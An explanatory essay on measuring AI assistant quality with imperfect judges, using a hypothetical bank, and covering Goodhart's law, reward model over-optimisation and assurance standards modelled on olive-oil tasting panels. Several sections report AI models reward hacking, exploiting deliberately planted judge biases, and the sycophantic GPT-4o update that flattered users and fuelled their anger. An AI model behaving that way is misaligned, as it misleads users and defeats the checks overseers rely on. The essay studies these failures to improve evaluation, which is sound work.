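The bank doesn't need a perfect judge to estimate how many of its replies are good. It needs to know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Suppose people label some replies, and it turns out that the judge passes 90% of the good ones and fails 60% of the bad ones. The first figure is the judge's *sensitivity*, Se, and the second is its *specificity*, Sp. If t is the true share of good replies, the share that the judge passes is:

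p = Se × t + (1 − Sp) × (1 − t)

The first part is the good replies that pass, and the second is the bad ones that slip through. Solving for t gives:

t = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If the judge passes 62% of all replies, the share that are actually good is t = (0.62 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.5, or 44%. In a sample of 1,000 replies, 440 would then be good. The judge would pass 396 of those and 224 of the 560 bad ones, or 620 in total. A bank that reported the judge's raw 62% would therefore claim that most of its replies were good, although 56% were bad.

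Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The formula fails if Se and Sp add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad replies equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

The corrected figure can still be quite uncertain. If the bank had people label 200 replies chosen at random, the margin of error on the 44% would be about 12 points either way. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 7 points, so the bank would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. The corrected figure has the wider margin because the bank has to estimate Se and Sp from few replies, and dividing by 0.5 doubles any error in the top line of the formula.

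*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a more general method and makes better use of a random sample. It starts with the judge's average over all replies, then corrects it by the average difference between people and the judge on the labelled ones:

Estimate = (judge's average on all replies) + (average of human label − judge's verdict on labelled replies)

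Suppose people pass 90 of the 200 labelled replies (45%) and the judge passes 128 (64%). The judge's pass rate is 19 percentage points too high on this sample, so we subtract 19 points from its 62% pass rate on all the bank's replies, which gives an estimate of 43%. This is slightly lower than the 45% that people passed because the judge's pass rate was slightly higher on the sample than on all replies. The same method works for average 1-to-5 scores and other statistics.

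A later version of the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the lenient judge, this reduces the margin of error from about 7 points to about 6, as if the bank had 270 human labels instead of 200. A weak judge therefore saves very little human work, even after a proper correction. If the judge were right about 95% of both good and bad replies, and the bank had 10,000 replies to score, the 200 labels would give as precise an estimate as nearly 1,000.

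Dell and Rambachan explain that a random sample labelled by people supports valid conclusions however biased the AI judge is. The bank learns about the judge's errors from the labels, so it doesn't have to assume anything about how the judge works. Without such a sample, the conclusion depends on the judge making the same kinds of error in a new setting as in the old one.

That assumption can easily be false when the bank changes its assistant. Suppose the old assistant's bad replies were curt and the new one's are gushing, and the judge fails 60% of the curt replies but only 40% of the gushing ones. If 44% of the new assistant's replies are good, as before, the judge will pass 73% of them. A correction based on the old specificity would estimate that 66% are good, and the bank would report a 22-point improvement even though quality hadn't changed. The bank should therefore label a new random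 sample for each assistant, and again whenever it changes the judge.

### When the human label is not the truth

These corrections treat the human label as the truth. This is reasonable for the bank's refund rules, because a careful person with the rules in front of them will rarely be wrong. It is less reasonable for tone, because customers can disagree about it. Suppose 60% of bereaved customers find all the bank's replies suitable, and 40% find them all cold. If the bank labels each reply by majority vote, every reply counts as good, and the corrected pass rate is 100% despite the 40% who are unhappy.

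The bank could instead have one randomly chosen customer label each reply. The corrected figure would then be about 60%, which is a fair estimate of the share of favourable verdicts. But the bank would get the same figure if every customer found 60% of the replies suitable and the rest cold. In that case it should fix the bad replies, whereas if customers disagree about which replies are suitable, it may need to write differently for different people. To tell the two cases apart, it needs each customer to label several replies.

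It makes little sense to call a judge wrong for disagreeing with one person when it agrees with another. TASTE has this problem because each label records one researcher's preference. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparison scores from other researchers contradicted the label, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the majority.

Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort 129 disagreements from the discussions by their main cause. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and rereading it would settle the disagreement. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and evidence that might settle these disagreements often doesn't exist yet. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, which no experiment can settle.

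Dell and Rambachan distinguish *construct validity*, whether a definition captures the concept, from *observational validity*, whether a procedure applies that definition correctly. Human labels can correct problems with observational validity. But if the bank has defined the right tone as polite, plain and calm, and its customers want warmth, correcting the judge will only give a more accurate count of the replies that fit the bank's definition.

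### Consistency

Defenders of model judges can argue that people are hardly a better standard. Raters get tired, change their minds and disagree, while a model can apply the same instructions to every reply. They have a point, since Arena voters became pickier as chatbots improved, which made their verdicts from different months hard to compare. An unchanging judge would not drift this way, so it can be good at detecting changes in an assistant. But the bank has to keep using the same version, and Dell and Rambachan note that companies frequently retire their models.

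A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. A program that passes every reply containing the word "sorry" would always give the same verdict on the same reply, but it would be useless as a measure of tone. In the TASTE results, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its probabilities by only about 3 points when it saw the same pair again in the same order, yet it matched the researchers' labels no better than chance. Several models that agree are not much more reliable than one if they learned from similar text and share the same leniency.

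Caban's survey shows that agreement can also depend on the question. Caban and three language models from different companies each classified the 55 papers. They agreed closely on whether a paper reported a chance-corrected statistic (an alpha of 0.834), which anyone can check by reading the paper. But when they judged whether the statistics suited each study's design, their estimates of the share with a problem ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%.

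## What happens when a score becomes the target

So far, the bank has used scores only to find out how good its replies are. Once it also uses them to choose replies, train its assistant or pay its staff, the scores start to affect the replies. A score that was a fair measure of quality may stop being one.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Of the several ways to count money, each country tended to choose the one that had tracked national income most steadily. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online article that appears to be the British economist Charles Goodhart's own account, reports that many of these relationships between money and income had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed worst for the counts that central banks had chosen as targets.

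Goodhart said at a Sydney conference in July 1975 (papers published by the Reserve Bank of Australia) that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Radix UK's *Big data* quotes a later interview in which he called this a throwaway line in a speech. The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. It is more sweeping than Goodhart's, which described only a tendency.

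The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the 1970s from studying public programmes. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he hadn't committed, which made the statistics less accurate and the courts less just.

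Campbell thought school tests could be a good guide to what pupils know when they are taught normally. But in Texarkana, where a programme paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, the contractors taught pupils the answers to the test questions.

### Four ways a score can fail

These laws describe a pattern without explaining it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. Each could affect the bank's thumbs-up ratings:

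- *Regressional Goodhart* comes from random error. The replies with the best ratings are partly good and partly lucky, because some happened to reach generous customers.
- *Extremal Goodhart* happens when a relationship breaks down outside its usual range. Among ordinary replies, customers may prefer longer ones because they include the deadline and the link. That doesn't mean they would like a reply of two thousand words.
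- *Causal Goodhart* happens when someone changes the score without changing the quality. Satisfied customers often press the thumbs-up button, but making the button bigger won't solve more of their problems.
- *Adversarial Goodhart* involves someone with a different goal. If the bank pays its chat team according to ratings, the team may ask only cheerful customers to leave one.

The remedies differ. Collecting more ratings per reply reduces random error but does nothing about the bigger button or the cheerful customers.

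### Why the best score is partly luck

Random error causes trouble even if nobody cheats and the score is unbiased. Suppose that:

Score = quality + error

Suppose a reply's score is its quality plus random error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. If a bank picks a reply that scored 3 points above average, quality and luck probably both contributed. Since quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of the 3 points on average, so the bank should expect the reply to be only 1.5 points better than average.

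Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If the error averages zero, it is:

Expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction at the end is the score's reliability, which is 0.5 here. If it were 0.8, the bank could expect 2.4 of the 3 points to be real.

In this simple case, choosing by score still works. A reply that scores 4 is probably better than one that scores 3, but by less than a full point. The bank would be wrong to report the winning score as the reply's quality. It can instead have the chosen reply scored again by new raters, whose errors did not influence the choice.

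Rare, large scoring errors are more dangerous than ordinary ones. Suppose quality and ordinary error each have a standard deviation of 1 point, but one reply in 1,000 triggers a fault in the scoring program that adds 20 points. If the bank generates 100 replies and keeps the one with the highest score, that reply will be about 1.6 points better than average. If it generates 1,000, the fault will probably affect at least one, and the bank will keep an affected reply however bad it is. The expected gain falls to about 1.0 point, compared with 2.3 without the fault. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The effect is weak when errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring items.

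### Pushing a reward model too far

AI developers have often trained assistants with a *reward model*, a language model that learns from human choices to predict which replies people will prefer. Developers can use its scores in two ways. In *best-of-n* selection, the assistant writes n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, developers use the scores as rewards to train the assistant itself.

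Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how far a developer can push such a score before quality suffers. Because this would have required a huge number of human ratings, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used the gold model to pick the preferred reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on these choices. They then used the trained models as proxies for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting replies with the gold model.

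As they pushed harder, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is *over-optimisation*. Two formulas described the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

R is the improvement in the gold score, and d is how far the assistant's replies have moved from where they started, calculated as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

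For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, picking the best of 40 replies improves the gold score by 0.83, the best of 1,000 by 0.66, and the best of 60,000 by only 0.16. These values of α and β are made up, but the researchers chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it held at 60,000.

Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons in which longer answers were usually better may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Larger proxies and more comparisons allowed more real improvement, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance.

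The experiment used models from the GPT-3 family, so its numbers are mostly of historical interest. It also treated the gold model's choices as correct by definition, which left out the error introduced when real raters sometimes choose replies that only look good. The general pattern has appeared elsewhere, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't stop over-optimisation.

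### Training on rubrics

Many developers now train models on rubric scores, with a model judge marking each reply. A criterion of the kind Aich and colleagues call "hackable" gives a few bad replies undeserved marks when the bank uses the rubric only for marking, but if the bank uses it for training, the assistant learns to write more of those replies.

Training on rubrics can still work well. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions about medicine and science. A language model wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. In relative terms, the best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than a model trained on the judge's plain 1-to-10 ratings, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

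In the best version, the judge read the rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. Part of the benefit came from the reference answers. In one comparison on HealthBench, a model trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer during training raised the score to 31.7%, and using rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%.

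GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench test, so the model may have learned partly to write answers that this judge scores highly. The multiple-choice result is harder to explain this way, since each question had a correct option.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this worry directly. *Reward hacking* means raising a training score without doing the job better. The researchers trained similar models using either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three leading models then marked the same replies with the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit were rejected by all three panel models.

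With the weak judge, the false share of apparent new progress on medical questions rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges wrongly gave credit to replies that met only part of a criterion, never stated the required point, or were merely on the same topic. HealthBench scores peaked and then slipped under the weak judge, but kept improving under the strong one.

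Using a stronger judge solved only part of the problem. The researchers asked the three panel models to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

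A likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Rubric writers can easily list what a reply should contain, but they can't list every way it might be wrong or tedious. The bank's refund rubric had the same weakness, since it gave full marks to a paragraph that explained three rules when the customer needed one.

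Language models made both judgements, so the experiment doesn't show that patients or doctors would prefer the original. But model judges usually favour long answers, so that bias can't easily explain why they favoured the shorter replies. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setup only once, and they haven't shown that changing the rubric's balance would fix the problem.

### Planting a bias in the judge

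In ordinary training, nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces some deliberately. The researchers added half a point to a reply's score if it had a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a certain format or self-praise. They also recorded the score without the bonus to see when the two scores began to diverge.

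The model learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. Before training, it scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it to 44.4, so a biased reward can produce some improvement, which makes it harder to notice that training without the bias would have produced more.

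The model found some biases much sooner than others, after anywhere from 68 to 478 training steps. It found them fastest when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good replies. A bonus for apologies would therefore be risky for the bank. If the assistant's better replies to complaints often contain an apology, training will reinforce apologies along with everything else that makes those replies good, and the assistant may soon apologise to people asking about opening hours.

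Some of the hacked models scored only slightly lower on Arena-Hard, a general test in which another language model compares answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge shared some of the planted preferences. A second model judge may therefore miss a problem if its preferences are similar to the first one's.

Developers are trying several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to tailor its replies to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. To decide when to stop training, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest letting the model write replies with the rubric in view, then measuring how likely it would be to write the same replies without it. In their runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's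 marks. But it shows only whether the model is still learning the rubric, so the bank can't use it to detect gaps in the rubric itself.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of a misleading reward signal comes from an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update to the public on 24 and 25 April 2025. It made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that the model told users what pleased them at the expense of what was true or good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

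OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

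The update then generally did well on *offline evaluations*, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts. OpenAI also ran *A/B tests*, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked with the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

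An OpenAI update had good results, but a few people felt vaguely uneasy about it, and the company had to decide whether to hold it back. OpenAI released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not working as it should. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

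The A/B test was a weak check on this fault. The new training signal rewarded replies that users liked at the time, and the test measured much the same thing, so a model that had learned to please people would probably pass. The staff were useful partly because they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended instead.

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer to try models early, and add sycophancy tests to its release process.

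OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs-up signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed. It also didn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt this way about every update, their warning in April would have carried little information.

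### Turning an unease into a test

The case also supports measurement, because sycophancy turned out to be partly measurable once people knew what to look for. An evaluator can ask a factual question, wait for the correct answer, and then say "I don't think that's right" to see whether the model gives in. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%.

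In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In their experiments, sycophantic replies made participants surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel. Participants still rated these replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. This is direct evidence that user ratings can reward the sycophancy that OpenAI described.

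These figures are for 2025 models, and the two tests cover different things. A model might stand by a fact under pressure and still encourage someone to send an angry letter to their sister. A sycophancy score can become a target too. If the user is wrong in every test prompt, a model can get a perfect score by always disagreeing. The evaluator therefore has to include cases where the user is right, and people still have to talk with the model to find faults that no test covers yet.

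### Nonsense essays with high marks

People can exploit a score even when no AI is being trained on it. Many large examinations use software to help mark essays. Les Perelman, a former director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suspected that such software rewarded length and rare words more than sense. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL generator, a program that turns a few keywords into a long, grammatical but meaningless essay. Its essays got high marks from several scoring programs, including e-rater, which the Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate study.

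ETS replied that a human reader also marks each GRE essay, and that another person steps in if the two marks differ too much. Its researchers later built a detector for BABEL essays. In 2018, Nitin Madnani, a research scientist at ETS, argued that a student who could put everything the software looks for into an essay would be writing well rather than gaming the system.

The human reader is the best of these defences, because anyone who reads a BABEL essay can see that it is nonsense. The detector recognises one program's style and may miss essays generated by a different program. Madnani's argument would hold only if the software measured everything that makes an essay good, and BABEL shows that it didn't.

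Perelman's test also doesn't show that e-rater was useless for ordinary essays. Students who write longer essays with a wider vocabulary often do write better, and candidates can't take a generator into the exam room. The greater danger is in the classroom, where schools that know what the software counts have a reason to teach pupils to write long essays full of unusual words, as the contractors in Texarkana taught the answers to the test.

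### Coming to value what is scored

A teacher who reluctantly teaches to a score still knows what good writing is. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is concerned about teachers who forget. He uses the term *value capture* for what happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and start thinking in terms of that version instead. For example, someone may start exercising to feel healthier and end up caring mainly about their daily step count.

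The bank's complaints team may begin by wanting bereaved customers to feel looked after. After a few years of monthly tone scores, the team may call a month good simply because the score was high. This is harder to correct than ordinary gaming of the score, because the people who would have noticed that the replies had become cold no longer check for that.

Nguyen's case rests more on examples like these than on measurements of how often value capture occurs. In experiments, accounting researchers have found a related effect they call *surrogation*, in which managers start to treat a measure of a strategy as if it were the strategy. They do this more when their pay depends on a single measure than on several. A simple number can also help, as when a step count gets someone walking who otherwise wouldn't.

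Organisations may also have good reasons to rely on numbers they know are crude. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to strict quantitative rules largely when outsiders distrust them. The US Army Corps of Engineers developed its rules for weighing costs and benefits under pressure from rival agencies and other opponents. Victorian actuaries, who had more standing, could insist that their work required judgement. The bank's position is closer to that of the Corps. Its experienced staff may judge tone better than any rubric, but a consumer group has no reason to trust their judgement.

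The consumer group would be right to be cautious, because people can also game judgements made without metrics. A supplier can charm the bank's directors over lunch, and a famous name can make ordinary work look better. In a 2022 experiment, the economist Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 65% of those who saw only the co-author's name.

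A third group saw no author's name, and 48% recommended rejection. These reviewers still judged the paper as a whole, without a rubric or a score, but neither author's reputation could influence them. When the bank chooses between two assistants, it could likewise hide the suppliers' names from the staff who read the replies.

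## What an assurer can certify about a subjective quality

The consumer group still wants to know whether to believe the bank. An outside firm that signs a statement about the assistant risks its reputation and may have to pay damages if the statement is false. Assurers therefore prefer claims that any competent colleague would judge the same way, and competent colleagues can disagree about whether the assistant is helpful.

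### Rules that need a yes or no

According to the CDEI, ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit rules for AI, wants rules that are binary, measurable, unambiguous, open to public revision, based on consensus, and possible to implement. Under its *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, an auditor can certify compliance or report non-compliance, but cannot certify partial compliance. The auditor is liable for the report, and ForHumanity expects auditors to presume non-compliance when a rule is ambiguous. A commenter in *Independent Evaluations*, from the US government agency NTIA, likewise argues that liability is a reason to keep AI audits close to yes-or-no questions.

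ForHumanity's rules leave more room for judgement than this suggests. Some of them say SHOULD, and an organisation can comply with these by either following the recommendation or documenting why it accepted the risk of not doing so. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, ForHumanity plans to handle grey areas by splitting the issue into binary parts or requiring disclosure. An auditor may be unable to decide whether the bank's idea of good tone is right, but can easily check whether the bank has published it. But a bank with a poor standard could then pass by disclosing it.

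The EU's AI Act also favours criteria fixed in advance. The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the rule, which requires companies to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The rule does not apply yet, because an amending law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, but an assistant that only answers questions about fees would probably fall outside the list.

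Even where the rule applies, a subjective metric can be defined in advance. "At least 80% of bereaved customers find the tone suitable" has a metric and a threshold. Fixing both early stops the bank from choosing a pass mark after it has seen the scores.

### What assurance standards allow

Under the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, organisations measure the most significant risks first and document the ones they will not or cannot measure. The bank is then under less pressure to replace tone with something it can count. But a note that the bank did not measure tone gives the consumer group no evidence about tone.

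ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard for assurance, requires suitable criteria in the sense described earlier, so an assurer can't use "its tone is right" as a criterion. But the standard does allow assurance on subjective matters. If a measurement has significant built-in limitations, the practitioner describes them in the report where appropriate. If the criteria are designed for a special purpose, the report warns readers that the result may not suit other purposes.

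ISAE 3000 also has two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the bank has stated its customer ratings correctly. For *limited assurance*, the practitioner does less work and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the ratings are misstated. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes algorithm audits modeled on financial audits, but notes that AI auditing lacks the agreed standards and official certification bodies that accountants have.

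### How tasters certify olive oil

A judgement by human senses can have legal force. In the EU, a company can sell olive oil as "extra virgin" only if the oil meets chemical limits and passes a test by a trained tasting panel. According to the European Court of Auditors' *Control systems for olive oil in the EU* (2026), tasting has been part of the marketing rules since 1991 and has the same legal value as laboratory analysis. Olive oil is the only food for which EU law explicitly requires tasting.

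The International Olive Council's *Guide for the Selection, Training and Quality Control* (2024) treats the group of tasters as the measuring instrument. It recommends starting with two or three times as many candidates as the panel needs. The panel leader sets out 12 glasses of diluted oil in order of strength. After the candidate smells them and leaves the room, the leader removes one glass and closes the gap. The candidate then has to put the glass back in its place. Each candidate does this with four glasses for each of four attributes, such as rancid or bitter. The leader rejects anyone who misplaces a glass by more than three positions, or whose squared errors over all 16 glasses add up to more than 34.

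New tasters then train for about 40 hours on samples with known scores. If a taster consistently scores rancidity too high, the leader can see this and keep training them.

The International Olive Council's *Method for the Organoleptic Assessment of Virgin Olive Oil* (2024) sets out the test. Eight to twelve tasters work silently in separate booths. Each receives about 15 ml of oil, kept at 28°C in a covered glass marked only with a code. They should taste no more than four oils in a session, and they clear their mouths with a slice of apple. They mark the strength of each attribute on a 10-centimetre line. The method lists the defects and usually gives their causes. Mustiness, for example, comes from olives that grew mould in damp storage. Tasters must set aside their personal tastes and report only what they perceive.

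The leader then finds the median score for each attribute. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2104* (2022), extra virgin oil needs a median of 0.0 for its strongest defect and above 0.0 for fruitiness. On a panel of nine, a defect median of 0.0 normally means at least five tasters found no trace of that defect.

The panel must also check how much its members disagree, using a *robust coefficient of variation*:

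CVr = 100 × s* / Me

s* = (1.25 × IQR) / (1.35 × √N)

Me is the median, N is the number of tasters, and IQR is the difference between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ordered list. In the method's worked example, eight tasters give scores from 1.2 to 2.4, with a median of 1.75 and an IQR of 0.7. CVr is about 13%, so the result stands. If it were above 20%, the panel would have to taste the oil again.

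This check can't detect disagreement about a defect with a median of zero, because the formula divides by the median. For extra virgin oil, the limit can therefore apply only to fruitiness. If five of nine tasters found no rancidity and four found a lot, the median would be 0.0, and the panel leader would have to notice the disagreement when reviewing the tasters' sheets.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2105* (2022) covers the approval of tasting panels and appeals against their decisions. Each member state approves its own panels and reviews their performance every year. If a panel rejects an oil's declared category, the company can ask for assessments by two other approved panels, each of which tastes the oil in two separate sessions. For oil produced in the EU, the producing country must have approved at least one of these two panels. If both panels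 confirm the declared category, it stands. Otherwise the rejection stands and the company pays for both assessments.

Suppose each panel independently has a 70% chance of passing an oil. If the company appeals after a rejection, the chance that both new panels pass the oil is 49%, so the oil's overall chance of passing is about 85% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.49). For an oil that each panel has only a 20% chance of passing, the overall chance is about 23%. The appeal helps good oils much more than bad ones. It can't correct a wrong approval, because the procedure ends if the first panel passes the oil.

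### How well tasting panels agree

Across the EU, 93% of laboratory analyses find that an oil complies, compared with 68% of tastings. The European Court of Auditors calls tasting subjective, but tasters and laboratories test for different things, so the gap is not evidence that tasters are unreliable. The 68% is also not the compliance rate for oil in shops, because inspectors target risky products. When the auditors bought 28 oils without using a risk analysis to choose them, 26 complied.

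Checking whether panels agree about the same oils is more informative. In *Alignment and Proficiency of Virgin Olive Oil Sensory Panels*, six panels evaluated 334 commercial oils. They disagreed about the category of 21 oils (6%) and about the main defect of another 24. After a "formative reassessment", the researchers could classify all but five of the 334.

Panels may disagree much more about doubtful oils. *Analyzing the Organoleptic Quality of Commercial Extra Virgin Olive Oils* describes a test in which three recognised panels assessed six brands sold as extra virgin. The panels disagreed about the category of three brands. Even so, for five of the brands, at least two panels found that the oil was not extra virgin. Six brands are too few to estimate a general rate of disagreement, but the results show why one panel's verdict should be open to appeal.

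### What the bank can copy

The bank could copy much of this procedure. It could test whether prospective raters notice small differences between replies, and train them on replies with known faults. It could hide which assistant wrote each reply, have raters work alone, and set the pass mark before they start. Another panel could settle disputes.

The limit on disagreement is less suitable. Because the formula divides by √N, CVr falls as the panel grows, even if people disagree just as much. Suppose ten people rate the bank's tone from 1 to 5, and three give it 1, four give it 3 and three give it 5. CVr is 29%, which is over the limit. With 1,000 people divided in the same proportions, CVr is 4%, so the survey passes even though 300 people chose 1. The bank should therefore report the whole distribution instead.

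Olive oil is also more stable than an AI assistant. It deteriorates in heat and light, and the EU rules require inspectors to have packaged oil tasted before its best-before date, but tasters at the same session taste the same oil. An assistant can answer the same question differently each time, and a new model can change every reply. An assurer therefore needs a large sample of replies and has to specify which version the result applies to.

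The list of defects is probably the hardest part to copy. Experts can trace mustiness to mouldy olives and give trainees a sample of it, but there is no agreed reference sample of coldness. The bank could write its own list of faults in replies to bereaved customers, such as blaming the customer, joking, or asking again for a death certificate it already has. Trained raters could probably agree on these. Some replies would avoid every listed fault and still sound cold, as Sadler's argument about preset criteria implies.

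A tasting panel doesn't certify that people will enjoy the oil. Bitterness counts as a positive attribute, and tasters must record it even if they dislike it. The closest equivalent for the bank would be to claim that its replies are free of the listed faults, not that customers find the tone right.

### Rewriting "it is helpful"

An assurer can't sign "it is helpful" as it stands, but could sign a statement that answers the questions the phrase leaves open. Here is an example with made-up figures:

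| Question | Answer in the statement |
|---|---|
| Who judged? | 2,000 customers, half of whom the bank assigned at random to the assistant |
| On which tasks? | Questions about fees, refunds and lost cards in September 2026 |
| Against what alternative? | The bank's telephone staff, who served the other half |
| What did they find? | A week later, 71% of the assistant's customers said that their problem was solved, against 74% of the staff's |
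| With what spread? | The margin of error on the difference is 4 points. For the assistant, the share ranged from 84% for lost cards to 52% for refunds |
| For how long does it hold? | Six months, or until the bank changes the model, its instructions or the refund rules |

The measured difference was 3 points, but given the margin of error, the assistant could be anywhere from 7 points worse than the staff to 1 point better. The assurer can certify that the assistant met the bank's standard if the bank said before the trial that it would accept a gap of up to 10 points, but not if it set the limit at 5. The assurer should also report how many customers never answered the follow-up question, because those who gave up on the assistant may have been the least likely to reply.

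The assurer should make a separate statement about tone, counting customers as well as replies. For example, if 200 recently bereaved customers each read ten replies, the assurer might report that 150 customers found at least nine suitable and 30 found most of the replies cold.

The assurer signs that the figures are correct and that the bank obtained them as described. Readers still have to decide whether 71% is good enough for them. The bank might shorten the whole statement to "independently assured as helpful" in its advertising. Olive oil law deals with a similar problem by defining the words that companies may put on a label. For example, they may call an oil's fruitiness "robust" only if a panel gave it a median above 6.0. The assurer's contract could likewise forbid the bank to mention the assurance without the comparison and the date.

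### Certifying the result or the process

A bank that updates its assistant every month would need a new statement each time. It could instead ask the assurer to certify its release process, which may stay the same through many updates. The assurer would check that, before each release, the bank tests the assistant with customers, has staff read difficult conversations, and names someone with the power to stop the release.

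Official bodies have recently focused on processes and people. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, missed two deadlines for the standards that support the AI Act. The first of these standards appeared in October 2026 and covers the quality management systems of AI providers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify such management systems.

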